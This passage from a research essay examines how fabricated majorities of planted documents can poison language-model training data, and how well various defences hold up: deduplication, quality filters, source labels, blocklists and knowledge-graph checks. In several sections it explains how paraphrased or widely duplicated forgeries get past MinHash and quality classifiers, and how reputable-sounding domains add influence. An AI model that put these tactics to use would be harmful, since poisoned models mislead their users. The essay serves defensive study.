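A different approach can recover the truth from a minority without looking for copies. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city there, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

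The researchers therefore also asked what share of other people would say "yes". People who answered "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, while those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority, since they knew about Harrisburg and could guess that others didn't. As a result, "no" received more votes than people had predicted. The researchers' rule is to choose this *surprisingly popular* answer, which is correct here.

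They explain the rule with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes, Philadelphia is the capital, in a world where it is not, and 90% in a world where it is. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the predictions.

Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method based on votes and confidence alone can always work, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compared the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In their idealised model, the two questions produce the same votes and the same confidence:

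| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ, and they identify the right answer both times. In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

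A corpus rarely contains the predictions this rule needs. Most authors who name a capital don't say how many people they expect to agree. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" come closest, because they show that an author expects to be in the minority. Both people who correct misconceptions and conspiracy theorists often write this way. If 70 forged documents claim that most people have been deceived into believing A, then B, the planted answer, will seem more popular than its supporters expected, and the rule will choose it.

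Prelec and colleagues foresaw manipulation of this kind, in which someone predicts a falsely low vote for a favoured option. They suggest scoring respondents with a score that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. This can influence people taking a survey, but not people who have already written web pages. The rule also assumes one vote per person, so it does not protect against Sybil attacks. A developer could ask a language model to supply the missing predictions, but the model would have learned them from the same corpus.

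### What can separate the two worlds

Some evidence of independence is hard to fake after the fact. A page that an archive stored in 2015 can't be the work of a chatbot from 2026, and two laboratories that each measured something have different instruments and can make different errors. If the 30 documents that say A come from many years and places, while the 70 that say B appeared in one month, world 1 becomes more likely. But a real discovery also produces a burst of new documents, so the inference isn't safe. The dates would be stronger evidence for world 1 if the 70 documents also gave 70 separate accounts of the discovery, none traceable to an earlier source, because honest reports of one event normally lead back to the people who were there.

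The weight of a trusted anchor, such as a reference work, doesn't depend on how many documents disagree with it. If a reference work is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and it gives A as the answer, that favours A by 19 to 1. Someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 for B, because most documents supported it, should now favour A by about 2 to 1. Another 1,000 forged documents from the same operator should not change those odds. But the trust has to come from outside the disputed documents, for example from past checks or an institution whose identity has been verified. Otherwise, forgers can supply the anchor too. A second reference work that agrees multiplies the odds for A by another 19 only if it didn't copy the first.

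Checking a claim can break the symmetry, because the two worlds differ in more than their documents. A buyer can time the printer, and a lawyer can read the law. Even a reader limited to the corpus can compare a claim with facts that the forger didn't think to alter. To restore the symmetry, a forger who moved a country's capital would also have to forge the pages about its parliament and embassies, and then the facts connected with them, so the work grows with the number of connections.

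A language model may not use such evidence even when its corpus contains it. Pretraining counts the loss on each of the 70 forged documents in full, even if their shared mistakes show that one person wrote them. A program that checks for common authorship before training, or a system that consults a trusted source before answering, can make comparisons that the pretraining loss doesn't require.

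## Which defences help a model discount a fabricated majority

A defence helps against a fabricated majority if it reduces the weight of one repeated source more than the weight of many sources that agree. Most data-cleaning steps that developers already use have other purposes, such as saving computation and keeping out spam, and some make a fabricated majority larger.

### Deduplication and 500 paraphrases

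Exact deduplication computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and deletes documents with matching codes. It catches a press release pasted unchanged on 500 sites but misses a copy with a single altered word, because the alteration changes the code.

Near-duplicate deduplication usually relies on MinHash, which gives each document a list of numbers based on the short word sequences it contains. The chance that two documents have the same number at a given position equals their overlap, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers of the FineWeb corpus treated two documents as duplicates if they matched on all eight numbers in any one group. With 14 groups, the chance of a match at overlap *s* is

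1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

| Overlap between two documents | Chance that the software matches them |
|---|---|
| 90% | Above 99.9% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.09% |
| 10% | About 1 in 7 million |

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write 500 paraphrases of one claim, and any two of them overlap by 10%. MinHash would have only about a 2% chance of matching even one of the 124,750 pairs. At an overlap of 30%, it would match about 115 pairs, and about 385 of the texts would remain. MinHash works much better on text written from a template. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the examples of filler text repeated across websites and licences that differ only in a few names.

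Meaning-based deduplication can catch paraphrases. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes one method, SemDeDup, in which a small model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then groups the embeddings into clusters and deletes any document whose embedding is too close to another in its cluster. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of a collection of web pages about manufacturing. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on claim-checking software, adds a similar step because MinHash misses paraphrased claims.

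Most of the 500 paraphrases would then disappear, but so would honest documents that agree with each other. Suppose that 200 honest documents give the true answer to the same question. Of these, 80 are identical copies of a news agency's report, 40 are lightly edited versions of it, and 80 are articles by people who each investigated the matter themselves. If every method worked exactly as intended, the result would be:

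| Method | Planted documents left | Honest documents left | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| Exact deduplication | 500 | 121 | 81% |
| Near-duplicate deduplication | 500 | 81 | 86% |
| Meaning-based deduplication | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One document per independent source | 1 | 81 | 1% |

Exact and near-duplicate deduplication increase the planted share because they delete newspapers' reprints of agency reports but miss the forger's reworded documents. Deleting the reprints is reasonable, since they all come from one source, but so do the forger's documents. Meaning-based deduplication leaves the true and false claims tied, because it doesn't separate 80 people who reached the same conclusion from one person who wrote it 80 times.

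Deduplication by embedding similarity can also delete the wrong side of a dispute, because embeddings may place opposite claims about the same subject close together. The method in *DecomposeRL* keeps the first claim and removes later ones that resemble it. Applied to a whole corpus, such a rule could keep a planted review that recommends one printer over another and delete an honest review that recommends the opposite.

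Chang and colleagues' results suggested that rewording planted text weakens its effect only slightly, and a second experiment supports this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing inserted passages of 100 tokens. They then measured how well a test could distinguish these passages from similar ones the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 when a passage appeared ten times verbatim, 0.87 when the repeats each had four tokens replaced, and 0.59 when it appeared only once. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording also come to change a model's parameters in the same way. If so, paraphrasing will weaken an attack less as models improve.

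Some developers even give a document more weight when it has copies. The *K2-V2* (2025) team gave web documents with two to five duplicates a weight of 3 and those with more than 1,000 a weight of 10, although its report calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". *FineWeb2* (2025) found that such weighting generally improved models. Under the K2-V2 weights, one article with more than 1,000 copies counts as much as ten unique articles by ten authors. An attacker who posted each of the 500 paraphrases on two sites would raise their combined weight from 500 to 1,500. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) caps the weight of very large groups of duplicates as likely spam, but such a cap would not affect groups of two. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a more cautious approach that treats the number of copies as one quality signal among many.

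### Quality scores and truth

Quality classifiers score each document separately, so they can miss a fabricated majority, where the deception lies in how the documents relate to each other. Each of the 70 invented printer reviews could deserve a high score.

As in Olmo 3, the scores measure form more than accuracy. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the classifier behind the FineWeb-Edu corpus was trained on a language model's ratings of pages' educational value. *RedPajama* (2024), another public dataset, includes a signal for how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia. A false article written like an encyclopedia entry could score well on both.

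Zhang and colleagues tested quality filters on Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14). The classifier for another corpus, DCLM, would have kept 42.6% of the faulty text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. Filters for computer code barely changed the share of Poison Fountain's code samples that contained faults, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

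The six language models that Zhang and colleagues tested as content checkers were unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with human judgments ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the three human annotators reached 0.92 with one another. The researchers recommend checking either the content or the source of a document. They point out that members of online communities had publicly disclosed all three sites whose junk reached Common Crawl, so developers could have blocked them. However, the organisers of a covert campaign are unlikely to disclose their sites.

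### Source labels during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining usually gives a model a document's text but not its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out of the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. They removed the names for the last 10% because models trained with names throughout performed poorly when the names were missing.

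A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing the domain names with random strings worked equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together rather than from the site's reputation.

To discount a fabricated majority, a model needs to group documents by source. If all 500 paraphrases of a claim carry the same source label, a model could learn the claim as a peculiarity of that source. If they are on 500 different domains, each label appears only once, so the labels don't group the paraphrases together. Gao and colleagues did not test source labels on false claims or poisoned data, or study how they interact with post-training.

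Putting the labels in front of questions also affected the model's answers. Accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge was 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, which suggests that the model responded to the words in the name. An attacker might therefore benefit from choosing a domain that sounds reputable.

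The method may also have a drawback for ordinary users. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt without metadata. They caught up when the prompt was longer, but many questions to chatbots are short.

### Source weights and blocklists

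Developers can also change how much each source counts. To outweigh 500 planted documents, 20 trusted ones would each need a weight above 25. That is more than twice the highest weight in K2-V2, and any mistakes in the trusted documents would get the same extra weight.

A cap on each site's total weight deals with repetition more directly. If the 500 documents are on five sites, and no site can count for more than one document, they count as five. But the same cap would count the work of 300 independent researchers as one document if it were all on their university's site. An attacker could also get around the cap by registering more domains, as we would expect from Douceur's work on forged identities.

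A blocklist removes everything from a known operator and leaves honest agreement elsewhere intact, so it is the best of these methods against a network that investigators have already exposed. TildeOpen's developers used one against sanctioned Russian sites, while FineWeb's blocklist targeted adult content. Operators can evade a blocklist by moving to new domains or getting their claims onto sites that no developer would block, such as Wikipedia. Blocking the shop that hosts the 70 invented printer reviews would also delete its genuine reviews.

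### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their software extracts each medical claim from an answer, for example that a drug treats a disease, and looks it up in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the established relationships between them. It flags any answer with a claim the graph does not support. The graph is fixed in advance, so publishing another 500 documents on the web would not change which claims it supports.

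The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 81.3% of the content it flagged was harmful (its precision). However, the reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the two measures, implies a precision of about 80.3%.

Precision would probably be much lower in everyday use, where fewer answers are harmful. If half of the tested passages were harmful, the screen must have wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 10 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 220 others, for a precision of 4%. A developer might use such a flag to trigger further checks, but not to block an answer.

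Medicine suits the method because experts agree on much of the reference material. Contested news has no agreed reference, and a true report of very recent events would not be in the graph yet. Even in medicine, a fixed reference can fall behind. *HealthContradict* points out that both knowledge and misinformation change quickly during a health crisis.

### Verifying synthetic data

Developers who train models on machine-written text can check it first. Luo and colleagues had a model write new questions about skills it was weak at. They kept the questions on which the model's sampled answers moderately disagreed, and used a stronger model to verify the answers. On four reasoning benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.1% to 72.9%. Two common ways of generating questions raised it to at most 71.5%. Every method used the same verifier, so the extra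 gain came from the choice of questions. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which verification prevented model collapse and detecting machine-written text made the collapse less severe.

These results may not extend to planted claims. Anyone can check a mathematical answer by calculation, but a verifier trained on the same web data as the model may have learned the same falsehood. The selection rule also skips questions on which all the sampled answers agree, because these are either easy for the model or ones it gets confidently wrong. A model that had fully absorbed a planted claim would give the same false answer every time, so the rule would miss some of the worst errors.

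### Tracing, correcting and looking up answers

When a trained model gives a suspicious answer, its developer can try to find the training documents responsible. Searching the corpus for the answer's wording finds copies but misses paraphrases. Another method estimates how much the answer would change if one document were removed, but that change is tiny when many planted documents make the same claim. Suppose 500 planted documents contradict 200 genuine ones, and the model gives each answer as often as it appears in those documents. Deleting one planted document lowers the false answer's probability from 71.43% to 71.39%, while deleting all 500 lowers it to zero. The developer therefore has to test whole groups of documents, after first guessing which ones belong together.

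Better records of training data would help developers identify a fabricated majority. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work that added identifiers to training documents so that researchers could trace what a model had learned. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every request, so Zhang and colleagues had no fixed text to search for and traced it through crawl records instead. Similar records could show that 500 pages appeared in the same week or on the same server. These methods don't change the trained model, but developers can use them to find what to remove before training the next one.

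In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training a model on corrections restored the right answer to nearly all direct questions but sometimes damaged related abilities. This defence also requires someone to have already identified the false claim. A developer who generates 1,000 documents to correct a claim is also using the attacker's method, producing many texts from one source, and the model may learn the correction whether or not it is right.

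When a model retrieves from a chosen set of trusted sources, a developer can fix an error by replacing a page, but this doesn't erase what the model learned in training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that retrieval alone is not enough for medical systems, and recommends checking where retrieved content comes from and comparing answers with biomedical databases.

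Among defences applied after a model is trained, the retraining method of Schuster and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether sources are independent. It greatly reduced the effect of repeated tables in a model's input, but it also made the model treat two tables from different users more like one table that named both. The model became better at ignoring copies, but the experiment doesn't show that it learned to count independent sources. The researchers add that deleting repeated information without considering who published it would be neither easy nor appropriate in a real search system.

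### Official guidance and company disclosures

Official guidance on poisoning is mostly about tampering. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide hashes so that developers can check their downloads, and acknowledges that poisoned items are hard to find in a large corpus. Security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025, advising organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from and verify it with digital signatures.

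A hash or signature can show that nobody has altered a page since its publisher signed it, which helps protect honest sources from tampering. These checks don't expose dishonest sources, because a forger can also sign 500 false pages.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It does not prescribe a method, and it covers high-risk uses such as hiring rather than chatbots in general.

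Outsiders can tell little from public documents about whether companies look for coordinated falsehoods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplication with hashes, MinHash and a final comparison of the tokens, and says the developers accept some wrong deletions in return for speed. These steps find similar wording, regardless of who wrote it. Shilov and colleagues note that companies now disclose less about their training data, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues say that AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store.

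### Who chooses the trusted sources

Defences that rely on trusted sources give power to whoever chooses the sources, and those sources can be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A knowledge graph from that time would have flagged the true claim that bacteria cause many ulcers. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutions that drown them out. A government that chose the trusted sources for a national chatbot could use them to silence its critics.

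The objection is strongest when a developer deletes the documents that disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are initially equally likely. As in the earlier example, a reference work that is right 95% of the time favours its answer by 19 to 1. If three independent laboratories, each right 80% of the time, all report the opposite, their reports together favour the other answer by 64 to 1. The combined evidence then favours the minority view by more than 3 to 1. A filter that deleted the laboratories' reports for contradicting the reference work would leave only the evidence for the less likely answer.

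The objection is weaker against methods that look only at where documents come from. Counting 500 paraphrases by one operator as a single source requires no judgment about whether their claim is true, and it would protect a true minority view from a forged majority. Such methods can still cause harm if software counts campaigners who share a template letter as one person. But having no trusted sources isn't neutral either, because it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most.

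Developers could reduce the risk by choosing several references from institutions independent of one another, publishing the list, and labelling disputed documents instead of deleting them. When reliable sources disagree about a news event, a chatbot could present each account with its source and point out which reports rely on the same original.
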